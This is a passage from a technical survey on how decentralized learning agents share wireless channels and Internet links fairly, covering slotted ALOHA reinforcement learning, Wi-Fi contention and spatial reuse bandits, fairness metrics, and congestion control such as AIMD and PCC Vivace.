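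The global reward alone leads to complete capture, because it counts packets regardless of who sent them, so all agents get the maximum reward when one transmits permanently. To prevent this, every agent resets its values after M slots. The winner sends M packets in a row, and then all agents compete again. A threshold would not help, because the values never fall when there are no collisions. The agents do best with n − 1 null actions, so that each transmits with probability 1/n.

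Zhao and Dai compared the highest throughput each scheme could reach while keeping Jain's index, measured over 10 million slots, at 0.99 or higher. At one millisecond per slot, 10 million slots last almost three hours.

| Agents | Local reward | Global reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.747 | 0.983 |

The global figures follow from a short calculation. In a large group, a contest at probability 1/n takes about 2.7 slots, and the last of these already carries the winner's first packet. A turn of M packets therefore takes about M + 1.7 slots. Over T slots, Jain's index is approximately

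J ≈ 1 / (1 + n(M + 1.7)/T)

For 100 agents, an index of 0.99 allows turns of about 1,008 packets. Each turn wastes 1.7 slots, so throughput is 1,008/1,009.7, or 0.998. With 1,000 agents, turns must be about a tenth as long, so the same 1.7 wasted slots reduce throughput more.

Under the local reward, waiting agents transmit with the same probability during a hold and between holds. The ideal probability is close to zero during a hold, to avoid collisions, but 1/n between holds, to find the next holder quickly. Zhao and Dai's formulas imply that the best compromise for 100 agents is about 0.0005, a twentieth of 1/n. Collisions then spoil between 4 and 5% of the slots in a hold, and after each hold of about 500 slots the agents need about 22 more to find a new holder. Holds also end at random rather than on a timer, so their lengths vary widely. This variation lowers Jain's index, so holds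 have to be about half as long on average as under the global reward.

The global scheme also requires the receiver to broadcast every acknowledgement to all agents, and every agent to obey the reset. An agent that ignored the reset would keep transmitting through every contest, and no other agent could win. The fairness requirement is also lenient. Over 100,000 slots, the same 100 agents would score only about 0.5, because they would have had an average of one turn each.

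### One reward, several outcomes

In *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026) tested whether bandit algorithms can share the channel without knowing how many agents there are. Each agent transmits or waits, and receives 1 for a delivered packet, 0 for waiting and −1 for a collision. This is the contention game with a collision penalty of 1. Each agent sees only its own results. Each run lasts 30,000 slots.

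Szczech and colleagues compared three kinds of algorithm:

- Softmax keeps a score for each action, raises it when the reward beats the recent average, and converts the scores into probabilities.
- EXP3 also converts scores into probabilities. It is a no-regret learner even when the rewards follow no fixed pattern.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each action's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the higher draw. The discrete version counts how often each reward has occurred, while the continuous version gradually forgets old rewards.

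| Algorithm | Throughput | Sending probabilities with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Near 1/e in large networks | Almost equal |
| EXP3 | Near 1/e in large networks | Almost equal, slightly more spread |
| Thompson, continuous | 0.92 with 5 agents, below Softmax in large networks | A few near 1, most near 0 |
| Thompson, discrete | Near 1 at every size | One near 1, the rest near 0 |

With the same reward, transmitters shared the channel fairly under two algorithms, but some captured it under the others. In large networks, continuous Thompson sampling led to both capture and low throughput.

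The difference probably comes from how the algorithms respond to a small advantage, which lets one agent capture the channel when agents follow their best replies. Under Softmax, a small difference in scores changes the sending probability only slightly. Under discrete Thompson sampling, the distributions narrow as evidence accumulates, until the agent almost always takes whichever action looks better. An agent with a few lucky successes then sends constantly, and the others learn that sending leaves them worse off.

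Two design choices also helped Softmax. The designers tuned every algorithm's settings for both throughput and fairness on networks of 5 and 20 agents, so the result may not hold for Softmax with other settings. They also set the collision cost at 1, which puts the throughput of a large group's equal-sending equilibrium close to 1/e.

Szczech and colleagues named the Softmax version SALSA and measured how quickly its sharing evens out. With 20 agents, Jain's index reached 0.9 over windows of about 450 slots, whereas agents taking turns would score 1 over 20 slots. Zhao and Dai's local scheme needed windows of about 350 slots when set up with 19 null actions so that no agent ever holds the channel, but this setup requires knowing the number of agents. When agents could hold the channel, the scheme needed about 2,200 slots with the same 19 null actions, and with 300 it did not reach 0.9 in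 any window tested.

### Charging agents for waiting

*KISS* also uses a penalty of 1 for collisions, but its reward penalizes long waits too. An agent with a packet to send can wait for about 25 slots without penalty. After that, the penalty grows with each slot of waiting, up to a maximum of 1 per slot. Any transmission, even one that collides, resets the count of slots waited. Each agent has a small neural network that takes in the last ten slots and estimates the value of transmitting and of listening.

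With this reward, throughput stayed near 0.4 at every network size, Jain's index was high, and the agents' sending probabilities closely followed 1/n. The experimenters then changed one component at a time.

| Change | Throughput | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for waiting | About 0.85 with 35 agents | Below 0.1 from 30 agents |
| No penalty for collisions | Near zero from 25 agents | Below 0.2 at every size |
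| Memory of one slot instead of ten | Higher with 5 or 10 agents, similar from 15 | Much lower with 5 or 10 agents, high from 15 |

Without the waiting penalty, an agent loses nothing by staying silent, and capture is again a strict equilibrium. With the penalty, an agent that is shut out does best by transmitting about once every 26 slots, because the penalty for one collision is smaller than the penalty for a long wait. If 34 agents did this at unrelated times, an agent that always transmits would find only 26% of slots clear and would lose more from collisions than it gained from deliveries. Four shut-out agents doing the same would leave 85% of slots clear, so the penalty alone does not prevent capture in a network of five. This difference may explain why the longer memory mattered only in small networks.

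Without the collision penalty, an agent loses nothing by transmitting but can lose by waiting, so large networks reach the total collapse that Park and van der Schaar predicted. *KISS* found a similar pattern in DLMA, an older method that gives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for everything else. DLMA had high throughput but low fairness with up to 15 agents, and its throughput fell to zero with 20 or more.

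KISS agents train separately and exchange no messages, but the designer sets their reward, which includes two penalties that are not part of an agent's own throughput. The ablations show that fairness depends on both penalties. The result therefore applies to networks where one designer sets the reward on every device. It does not show that agents rewarded only for their own deliveries would learn to share.

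### Taking turns

SALSA and KISS share the channel fairly but leave more than half of the slots without a delivery. Fair sharing does not require this loss, because any agent that sends alone in a slot delivers one packet, so the total does not depend on which agent sends. If n agents take turns, each transmitting in every nth slot, throughput and Jain's index are both 1. Agents that choose at random cannot do this, because none of them knows when the others will be silent. They can avoid collisions by letting one agent send all the time, or share equally and accept collisions and empty slots. The apparent trade-off between throughput and fairness comes from this lack of coordination.

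Agents can learn to take turns if the protocol groups slots into a repeating cycle. In ALOHA-Q, a protocol from 2012, each agent sends once per cycle. The agent keeps a value for each slot in the cycle and adjusts that value after each success or failure (*Evolution of MAC Protocols in the Machine Learning Decade*, 2023). The update rule, given in *Towards Massive Machine Type Communications in Ultra-Dense Cellular IoT Networks* (2018), is the same as Zhao and Dai's. The agent always sends in the slot with the highest value.

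Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a collision, and α is 0.1. An agent that has long used a slot successfully values it at close to 1. If a newcomer tries the same slot, the established agent's value falls to 0.8 and the newcomer's falls from 0 to −0.1. The established agent stays and the newcomer tries elsewhere. Capture works the same way, except that here the winner takes only one slot per cycle and leaves the rest to the others.

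ALOHA-Q's performance depends on the length of its cycle. In the *KISS* experiments, it reached a throughput of 1 when the cycle had as many slots as agents. With 15 agents and a 10-slot cycle, throughput was 0.6 and fairness dropped, because ten agents had settled while five were still looking for a slot. A cycle that is too long wastes slots. Five agents in a 20-slot cycle can use at most a quarter of the slots, while five agents sending at random with the best equal probability would reach a throughput of 0.41.

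### How long it takes to agree on a schedule

*Collision-Free Schedule Acquisition through Slotted ALOHA* (Dester, 2026) calculates how long agents need to find a collision-free schedule. In the paper's protocol, an agent without a reservation transmits in each slot with probability c/n, where c is a constant. Once a packet gets through, the agent transmits again exactly one cycle later, and keeps doing so even after a collision.

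If n agents share a cycle of n slots, the average time until everyone has a place grows with n². Much of the delay comes from the last agent, which has only one free slot per cycle and transmits in it with probability c/n, so it needs about n/c cycles of n slots each. If the cycle has 2n slots, more than half of them are free until the last agent has a place, and the time grows only with n ln n, but the finished schedule leaves half the channel unused. In simulations with 32 agents, the average time was 605 slots with a 32-slot cycle and 149 with a 64-slot cycle.

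A few spare slots give most of the reduction in search time. With 10,000 agents and 100 spare slots, the schedule uses 99% of the channel, and the search takes about a thirtieth as long as it would with no spare slots, according to Dester's formulas.

Keeping a slot after a collision is essential when there are no spare slots. Over 8,192 slots, 32 agents achieved a throughput of 0.97 when they kept their slots and 0.10 when they gave them up after one collision, although Dester had not tuned the sending probability separately for the second case. *Decentralised Learning MACs for Collision-free Access in WLANs* (2010) had built this "stickiness" into an earlier protocol, in which a station is likely to stay with a successful slot after a few collisions. But if two agents begin with the same reservation and never give it up, they collide for ever. Dester proved that releasing a slot after a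 fixed number of consecutive collisions avoids this deadlock.

These protocols also rely on every agent sending only once per cycle. A selfish agent could send in another agent's slot as well as its own until the other agent left. In the ALOHA-Q example, seven consecutive collisions would push the other agent's value for its slot below zero. That agent would then move to any slot with a higher value, leaving the selfish agent with two slots.

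### Learning turns without a fixed cycle

Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get agents to take turns without knowing how many others there are. Their method, Fair Share RL, gives each agent a neural network, a record of its own actions and outcomes over the last 15 slots, and a clock that repeatedly counts from 0 to 15. The network receives the clock as four binary digits. Two agents can alternate using only the last digit, with one sending when it is 0 and the other when it is 1.

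An agent's reward depends on a weight w between 0 and 1, which is high if the agent has transmitted often in recent slots, with the latest slots counting most. On a single band, a success earns the agent 0.096 × (1 − w) and a collision loses it 1.06 × w. Waiting earns 0.0516, unless the agent has been silent for the whole recent period, in which case it loses 0.06. An agent that transmitted in the previous slot has a weight of at least about 0.5, so another success would earn it at most about 0.048, less than it would get for waiting. An agent that has not transmitted recently loses almost nothing if it collides.

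Zhang and colleagues compared this with a conventional reward of 3 for a success, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. The results for ten agents on one band, measured over the last 500 slots, were:

| Method | Throughput | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Fair Share RL without the clock | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Fair Share RL | 0.97 | 0.91 |

With the conventional reward, one agent captured the channel. Without the clock, throughput was little better than with random access. Ten agents cannot divide a 16-slot pattern evenly. The fairest division would give six agents two slots each and the other four one each, for a fairness index of 0.91, the same as the measured value.

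Across twelve combinations of agents and bands, average throughput fell from 1.00 to 0.97 and the average fairness index rose from 0.46 to 0.85. Some combinations had a much lower index, such as 0.63 for nine agents on two bands. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so part of the variation may be chance. They also chose the reward's coefficients by trial and error, so fairness again comes from the designer's reward.

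### What each method has to know

Methods that get closest to full throughput generally need more information, or more preparation by the designer, than those that stay near 1/e. In *Dynamic Multichannel Access via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sohaib, Jeong and Jeon, 2021), for example, each agent plans its transmissions over as many slots as there are active users, up to a limit. The agents adapt as users come and go, but they need to know the current number of users, and the access point has to broadcast the result on every channel.

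| Method | What the agent observes | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MTOA-G | Every acknowledgement | Number of agents, length of a turn |
| SALSA | Its own outcomes | Tuned settings, but not the number of agents |
| KISS | Channel outcomes while listening, its own outcomes | A designed reward |
| ALOHA-Q | Its own outcomes | A cycle length that matches the number of agents |
| Dester's protocol | Its own acknowledgements | Number of agents, to set the cycle and sending probability |
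| Fair Share RL | Its own outcomes and a slot counter | A designed reward |
| Sohaib and colleagues | Outcomes on all channels | Number of active users, updated as it changes |

All of them also assume that the agents agree on where each slot begins. Fair Share RL has the lightest requirements of the methods that reach nearly full throughput, but its agents must train for a long time on the live channel, and it does not guarantee equal shares.

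### Measuring alternation

Jain's index over a long period cannot show whether agents take turns, so a separate measure is needed. Papadopoulos and colleagues mainly use CALT, which is the average score over every window of n consecutive rounds. When every round has exactly one winner, a window's score is the square of the number of different winners divided by n.

Two agents, A and B, could win in the order ABABABAB or ABBAABBA. Each agent wins four times in both sequences, so Jain's index is 1 for both. CALT is also 1 for ABABABAB. For ABBAABBA, four of the seven windows contain both agents and score 1, while three contain only one agent and score 0.25, so CALT averages 0.68.

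Because CALT is slow to compute for large groups, Papadopoulos and colleagues also propose a faster measure called Rotational Periodicity. It averages two scores for each agent. One compares the agent's number of wins with an equal share, and the other compares its average wait between wins with the ideal wait of n − 1 rounds. For example, the sequence ABBAABBA scores 0.89.

This faster measure has a serious weakness in long records. An agent's average wait depends almost entirely on how many times it wins, because the rounds it does not win are divided among roughly that many waits. If A won the first 5,000 rounds and B the next 5,000, both would have an average wait of about one round and the measure would be close to 1. CALT would be about 0.25, the lowest possible for two agents when every round has one winner. The two measures ranked outcomes almost identically in the experiments by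 Papadopoulos and colleagues, but in those experiments the agents that waited too long also won too rarely.

Zhao and Dai's global scheme has a Jain's index of 0.99 over 10 million slots, but its CALT is only about 0.0001. CALT is low because, with 100 agents and turns of about 1,008 packets, most windows of 100 slots contain a single winner. Whether this matters depends on the traffic, since a wait of 100,000 slots between turns is acceptable for a sensor that uploads a day's readings but not for a phone call. Calculating CALT requires a record of which agent succeeded in each slot. The receiver can keep this record, but an agent that sees only its own outcomes cannot tell whether the group is taking turns.

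## Neighbouring Wi-Fi networks that tune themselves

Unlike slotted ALOHA agents, Wi-Fi devices check whether the channel is free before sending. This prevents many collisions but gives a selfish device more ways to gain. In a block of flats, the devices also belong to separate networks that receive one another's signals unequally, so one network can starve a neighbour of airtime without detecting it.

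### Listening and backing off

A Wi-Fi device with a packet to send waits until the channel has been quiet for a short fixed time. It then draws a random whole number from 0 to W − 1, where W is its contention window, and counts down by one in each quiet slot. The countdown pauses while another device transmits, and the device sends when the count reaches zero. If two devices reach zero in the same slot, their packets collide and each doubles its window, up to a maximum of 1,024, before trying again. A successful delivery resets the window to its minimum of 16.

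A device can gain an advantage in three ways. It can shorten its window, so its countdown reaches zero sooner than its neighbours' does. It can transmit with more power, so its signal survives more interference and more neighbours detect it and pause. It can also raise its sensing threshold, the signal strength above which it treats the channel as busy, so it keeps counting down through weaker signals.

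### The game of waiting windows

In 2005, Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues, in *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, analysed devices that cheat on the window. A cheater picks a fixed window W and keeps it even after collisions, so its probability of sending in any slot is

τ = 2/(W + 1)

Choosing a window therefore amounts to choosing a sending probability, and the equilibria match those of Park and van der Schaar's contention game. In each equilibrium, at least one cheater has a window of 1 and so sends constantly.

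When two cheaters choose windows from 1 to 1,024, there are 2,046 equilibria with a single winner and only one with total collapse. Čagalj and colleagues still consider collapse the most likely outcome, because every cheater tries to take the channel for itself.

All the cheaters would do better if they all used a longer window. In a simulated network of 20 devices, ten of them cheaters, the best common window was 30. But each cheater's deliveries are proportional to τ/(1 − τ), which equals 2/(W − 1), so a cheater that drops to a window of 10 while the other cheaters stay at 30 delivers about 3.2 times as much as each of them.

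The proposed remedy is for cheaters to punish one another. Each measures every device's throughput over an observation period, which it can do because it hears all their packets. If device j's throughput exceeds device i's by more than a set tolerance, device i jams j's packets for

jamming time = (rⱼ/rᵢ − 1) × observation time

where r is measured throughput. With a ratio of 3.2 and an observation period of 20 seconds, the jamming lasts 44 seconds. Over the full 64 seconds both devices deliver the same amount, so the shorter window has gained the cheater nothing.

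Jamming equalises throughput but wastes airtime, so the scheme works best if punished cheaters lengthen their windows. In one simulation, three of the ten cheaters started with windows of 5, 10 and 15. When they lengthened their windows in response to jamming, the network's total throughput was more than four times as high as when they did not.

Cheaters can also find the best window without knowing how many devices there are. One cheater lengthens its window slightly and jams the others until they match it. The group repeats this until lengthening it further no longer helps. In a simulation of 20 devices, seven of them cheaters, the cheaters stopped at a window of 20, which was also the best one.

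This arrangement divides throughput fairly only among the cheaters. In the simulation with ten cheaters, each cheater got about five times the throughput of a device that followed the standard. Jain's index is almost 1 among the cheaters but 0.69 across all 20 devices. Čagalj and colleagues speculate that the remaining devices would eventually start cheating too.

Punishment is also hard to target. Even with identical windows, one device's measured throughput was 6% above another's, because Wi-Fi shares access unevenly over short periods. A tolerance strict enough to catch small deviations therefore also punishes innocent devices. In numerical experiments, Queseth (2005), *The effect of selfish behavior in mobile networks using CSMA/CA*, found it difficult to punish greedy users enough to deter them. Detection takes time, and a receiver can sometimes decode a strong signal despite interference.

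### How one network silences another

The punishment scheme assumes that every device can detect every other, which is often untrue between neighbouring homes. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs* (Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks, A and C, on the same channel. A transmits at higher power, so C detects A and pauses whenever A sends. A does not detect C's weaker signal, so it sends without waiting for C. C can send only when A is silent, and may lose a packet if A starts sending partway through it, but A cannot tell from its own throughput that this is happening.

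A network can also starve because it sits between two others. If the outer networks always find the channel free, they often transmit at the same time, and their combined interference can drown out the middle network's signal even when neither would do so alone.

Rewarding access points for their total throughput does not solve this. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025), the outer two of three access points starved the middle one when all were trained only on a shared reward. Adding an individual reward restrained the outer two and gave the middle one some access, but reduced total throughput.

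Two neighbouring networks can both benefit from ignoring each other's transmissions. In one layout that Wilhelmi and colleagues simulated, two networks averaged 57 Mbit/s each when they took turns and 113 Mbit/s each when both raised their sensing thresholds and sent at the same time, which engineers call spatial reuse. In another layout, where each receiver was more exposed to the other network, ignoring the neighbour at full power reduced throughput to almost zero. Lowering both networks' power raised it to 62 Mbit/s each. The best settings therefore depend on where the devices are, which is the main argument for letting networks learn their settings.

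### The first selfish bandits

In *Collaborative Spatial Reuse in Wireless Networks via Selfish Multi-Armed Bandits* (2017), Wilhelmi, Cano and colleagues gave each network a bandit algorithm that chose one of three channels and one of four power levels. The reward was the network's own throughput divided by what it would get with no neighbours. All four algorithms tested brought four networks in a symmetric grid close to the proportionally fair optimum, a total of 441 Mbit/s.

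Throughput varied widely over time, which the averages did not show. The four networks had only three channels, so they could not each have their own. Under most of the algorithms they kept switching, and each network alternated between good and poor throughput. Thompson sampling settled more clearly on one action and gave the steadiest throughput. Letting the networks change settings one at a time also reduced the swings in the grid, but slightly lowered throughput.

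This first model had no listening or backoff. Interference lowered a network's data rate but never forced it to wait, so the model could not reproduce how A keeps C from transmitting.

The 2018 study added listening. Networks used Thompson sampling to choose between two channels, two power levels and two sensing thresholds. Wilhelmi and colleagues compared the selfish reward with a neighbour-aware one, which was based on the lowest throughput among a group of overlapping networks. The results depended on the layout:

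- With two networks in unequal positions, selfish learning gave the stronger one its maximum throughput and starved the other, which had no setting that could protect it. The neighbour-aware reward ended the starvation, and the stronger network gave up some throughput.
- In a symmetric grid of four networks with well-placed receivers, both rewards led to the optimum. Each network had a best setting that did not depend on what the others did.
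- When receivers were more exposed, neither reward led to the optimum, which required every network to use low power. A network that lowered its power alone suffered interference from the rest, while the others had no reason to follow.

The neighbour-aware reward also depends on which networks count as neighbours. In the layout with a starved middle network, the outer two networks' rewards left it out when only individually detectable networks counted. Counting every network fixed this. But in a layout with two networks that did not affect each other, counting both made learning worse, because the slower network's low throughput determined the reward whatever the faster one did.

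### Why selfish learners were fairer on average

Wilhelmi and colleagues then placed two, four, six or eight networks at random in a space of 10 by 10 by 5 metres, with 50 layouts in all, and let them learn for 500 rounds. Surprisingly, selfish learners got fairer results on average, as measured by Jain's index, than learners with the neighbour-aware reward. In dense layouts they also had higher throughput.

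Their explanation is that a badly placed selfish network can improve its own position, for instance by changing channel. The neighbour-aware reward depends entirely on the worst-off network, and in a crowded layout there may be no setting that helps that network. The reward then stays low whatever the other networks do, so they learn slowly.

The two rewards also encourage different kinds of fairness. If four networks get 60, 60, 60 and 5 Mbit/s, Jain's index is 0.79. With 100, 20, 15 and 10 Mbit/s, it is only 0.49, although the worst-off network gets twice as much. A reward based on the minimum is higher for the second outcome.

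The result concerns one neighbour-aware reward over a short learning period, so it does not show that selfishness is generally fairer than taking neighbours into account. An average over random layouts can also include networks that starve. *Learning-Based Channel Access in Wi-Fi* (Casasnovas, Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Iturria and colleagues in which sharing rewards greatly improved fairness and reduced starvation. The 2018 paper concludes that practical systems must take neighbours into account.

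Both kinds of learner also had higher average throughput than networks with fixed settings, but that baseline was weak. The fixed networks all used the same channel at full power, while the learners could spread over two channels.

### Internal regret

When receivers are exposed to interference, selfish learners can get stuck at high power, because lowering it helps only if their neighbours do the same. Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using a different measure of regret in *Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi*.

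The no-regret learners described earlier minimise external regret, which compares an agent's total reward with that of the best single action. Internal regret asks whether the agent would have done better by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. If r(k, t) is the reward that action k would have earned in round t, given what the other agents did, then

internal regret = max over j and k of Σ [r(k, t) − r(j, t)], summed over the rounds in which the agent played j.

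For example, suppose a network spends half its rounds on channel 1 and half on channel 3, and gets 60 Mbit/s on both. Channel 2 would have given it 70 in the channel 1 rounds and 40 in the channel 3 rounds. Always using channel 2 would have averaged only 55, so the network has no external regret, as long as always using channel 1 or always using channel 3 would not have beaten 60 either. But switching to channel 2 only in the channel 1 rounds would have averaged 65, so the network does have internal regret.

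Low internal regret leads to correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by disobeying. A traffic light is the usual example. Two networks that cannot send at the same time could follow a signal that tells one of them to send and the other to wait, since the waiting network would only cause a collision by sending. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that agents can coordinate this way without a real signal. If all of them use a procedure called regret matching, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

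That set includes every Nash equilibrium, however inefficient, so the theorem alone does not guarantee high throughput. The 2026 algorithm also differs from the original procedure in that it always plays the action with the highest preference, instead of choosing at random, and estimates the rewards of actions it did not play.

The estimate for each unplayed combination of power and sensing threshold is the expected share of airtime multiplied by the expected data rate. The airtime falls with the number of neighbours the network would hear and wait for. A penalty reduces it further if the network would silence a neighbour it does not hear, as A does to C. The estimate is zero if interference would prevent reception.

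For each alternative setting, the network stores a regret for not having switched to it. After each half-second round, it multiplies this regret by 0.95 and adds the latest estimated gain. It switches only when the regret for one alternative is large enough. With four settings and one better alternative, the rule implies that a gain of half the maximum throughput triggers a switch after seven rounds, while a gain below 15% of the maximum never does.

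Wilhelmi and colleagues simulated two networks and compared regret matching with fixed standard settings and with ε-greedy, a bandit that usually picks the action with the best record and sometimes tries one at random. With the access points five metres apart, both learners beat the fixed settings, which gave about 60 Mbit/s per network. At four metres, the best outcome required both networks to lower their power. The networks using regret matching learned to do this and got more than 80 Mbit/s each, while those using ε-greedy did no better than with the fixed settings.

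In 100 random layouts, regret matching improved average throughput, especially when the access points were farther apart, and usually raised the throughput of the worse-off network too. But with ε-greedy, each network used only its own throughput, while regret matching also estimated signal strengths between the networks and penalised starving a neighbour. The experiments do not separate the effect of internal regret from these two advantages.

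### Learning the channel and the window together

Casasnovas and colleagues let access points choose their channel, channel width and contention window from 84 combinations. An access point can use one of four basic channels, one of two pairs, or all four together. It earns a higher reward when a transmission takes less time, including the wait. A single learner among networks with fixed settings found an empty channel and reached up to 208 Mbit/s without slowing its neighbours, compared with 209 Mbit/s for the best fixed choice.

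A follow-up, *Performance Evaluation of Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Wi-Fi Channel Access* (Casasnovas, Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025), placed three selfish learning networks together. The algorithms tested included UCB, which favours actions with high or still uncertain rewards, LinUCB, which also takes into account how busy each channel is, and OSUB, which tries only settings close to the one with the best results so far. Each network had either one agent choosing all its settings or three agents choosing one setting each.

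| Algorithm | Agents per network | Average per network (Mbit/s) | Jain's index in a typical run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1 | 252 | 0.975 | Two networks share one pair of channels, the third has the other pair |
| UCB | 3 | 189 | About 1 | Each has a single channel |
| LinUCB | 1 | 243 | 0.973 | Same as UCB with one agent |
| LinUCB | 3 | 248 | 0.920 | One has a pair, the others a single channel each |
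| OSUB | 1 | 156 | About 1 | Networks keep switching |

No network starved in these runs. All devices were close enough to detect one another's transmissions, so none could block a neighbour that it did not detect. The OSUB networks had the lowest throughput but an almost perfect fairness score, because they kept reacting to one another's changes and all lost about the same amount of throughput.

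### From simulation to real homes

All these results for selfish learners come from simulations or mathematical models. The networks usually had one access point sending to one stationary device, with data always waiting to be sent. In a real home, several devices move about, send as well as receive, and are often idle, so the best setting may change before a learner finds it. The 2018 study also assumed that each network could measure its neighbours' throughput perfectly.

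*Machine Learning for Scalable Multi-AP Coordination in IEEE 802.11bn Networks* (2026) tests bandit learners on real radio hardware, where they adapted to radio conditions. In simulated random layouts, a version that also selected power raised total throughput by 80% on average over standard Wi-Fi access. But these access points coordinate their transmissions, so the results do not show how independent selfish networks would behave.

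Neighbours may also buy equipment that runs different algorithms. The 2026 regret-matching experiments used the same method on both networks, and that method's reward estimates rely on the other network acting in good faith. A network that lowers its power beside an aggressive neighbour could lose throughput, but the experiments did not include that pairing.

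## Senders competing for an Internet link

A router at the start of an Internet link stores arriving packets in a buffer and forwards them in order, so packets from different senders do not collide. When the senders together exceed the link's capacity, the queue grows and every packet takes longer to arrive. Once the buffer is full, the router discards packets. The link still runs at full speed, so overuse first appears as delay and loss. Total throughput falls when the discarded packets have already used capacity on earlier links.

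In congestion control, a sender adjusts its rate to avoid congesting the link. It cannot directly observe the link's capacity or how many other senders are using it. It can rely only on acknowledgements of its own packets, which show how many arrived and how long the round trip took.

### Adding slowly and cutting sharply

The classic rule is additive increase, multiplicative decrease. While the link has room, each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount. When the link is overloaded, each multiplies its rate by a fraction, such as one half.

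Suppose senders A and B share a link of 100 Mbit/s, starting at 80 and 10. Each adds 10 Mbit/s per step, and both halve their rates whenever the total exceeds 100. After one step they are at 90 and 20, a total of 110, so they drop to 45 and 10. Three more steps take them to 75 and 40, and they halve again.

| | A (Mbit/s) | B (Mbit/s) | Gap | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 70 | 0.62 |
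| After first cut | 45 | 10 | 35 | 0.71 |
| After second cut | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 | 0.92 |
| After third cut | 33.8 | 25 | 8.8 | 0.98 |
| After fourth cut | 31.9 | 27.5 | 4.4 | 0.99 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would stay at 70 Mbit/s. If they used multiplication for increases as well as decreases, A's rate would always be eight times B's.

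*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) proved a general version of this for linear rules, in which a sender's next rate is a constant plus a multiple of its current rate. If senders know only whether the link is overloaded, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include an additive part. A purely additive increase makes the rates converge fastest. Larger steps bring the total rate to its target sooner but make it overshoot more.

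The proof assumes that all senders receive the same signal at the same moment. Chiu and Jain warn that the proof does not guarantee convergence when feedback delays differ greatly. Delays do differ on the Internet, and under the standard rule a sender with a short round trip raises its rate faster than one with a long round trip.

### Choosing a more aggressive rule

The proof also assumes that everyone follows the rule. Suppose A cuts its rate by only 10% after an overload while B still halves its rate. In a steady cycle, each sender regains between overloads what it lost in the last cut. Both regain the same amount, so a tenth of A's peak rate equals half of B's, and A's peak is five times as high. Averaged over the cycle, A sends 6.3 times as much as B. If B also switches to 10% cuts, the two send equal amounts again, but overloads come five times as often as when both halved their rates.

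A user can gain an advantage even without changing the rule. Someone who opens nine connections against another user's one gets about 90% of the link.

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examines what would happen if every sender using TCP, the protocol that carries most Internet traffic, chose how much to increase and decrease its sending rate so as to maximise its own throughput. The Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient with an older version of TCP called Reno and routers that simply discard packets when the buffer is full, but very inefficient with a newer version called SACK.

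The difference comes from how a sender recovers from losses. A Reno sender that lost several packets at once often had to stop and wait for a timer to expire, so sending aggressively could reduce its own throughput. Under SACK, the receiver reports which packets are missing and the sender resends them without a long pause, which removes a penalty that had restrained selfish senders.

Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to routers could restore efficiency. The change builds on CHOKe, a method in which the router compares each arriving packet with one drawn at random from the queue and discards both if they belong to the same sender. A sender that fills most of the queue loses packets most often, and the router does not need to keep a record of each sender.

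### Vivace: choosing what senders want

Another approach lets senders pursue their own interest, but the designer chooses how they measure it. In Performance-oriented Congestion Control, or PCC, each sender tries slightly different rates, scores the results with a utility function, and moves towards the better rate. The outcome depends heavily on this function. *PCC* (2014) considers a natural one, the rate of delivered data minus the rate of lost data, and finds that the loss rate approaches 50% as the number of senders grows.

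The cause is the same as in the commons game. If the link has capacity C and the senders' rates add up to S > C, a fraction L = 1 − C/S of packets is lost. A sender with rate x has utility x(1 − 2L), and most of the extra loss it causes falls on others. At the equilibrium with n senders,

L = (n − 2) / [2(n − 1)]

Two senders lose nothing, but ten lose 44% of their packets. The link is still full and the senders get equal shares, so the waste does not show up in throughput or Jain's index.

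Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, designed a utility function that avoids most of this loss. Each sender maximises

u = x^t − b · x · G − c · x · L

where G is the rate at which the round-trip time is growing. The first term rewards sending, with diminishing returns because t is 0.9. The other terms penalise a growing queue and lost packets in proportion to the sender's own rate.

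To choose its next rate, a Vivace sender tries a rate 5% above its current one and another 5% below, each for about one round trip. It estimates the slope of its utility function from the difference in utility between the two, then changes its rate in the direction that increases utility. Repeated changes in the same direction become larger. In theory, this makes the sender a no-regret learner.

Dong and colleagues proved that Vivace senders sharing a link converge to equal rates. Leaving out the delay term makes the reason easy to see. When the link is overloaded, a sender stops changing its rate once the gain from sending slightly more equals the added penalty:

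t · x^(t−1) = c · L + c · (1 − L) · x/S

S and L are the same for all senders. As x increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so only one value of x satisfies the equation, and every sender must use it. A larger sender values extra throughput less and bears more of the loss it causes.

The proof requires all senders to have the same utility function, share a single bottleneck with a first-in-first-out queue, and follow an idealised version of the learning rule. b must also be at least t · n^(2−t) · C^(t−1) to keep a queue from persisting at equilibrium. The chosen value, 900, is enough for 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbit/s link.

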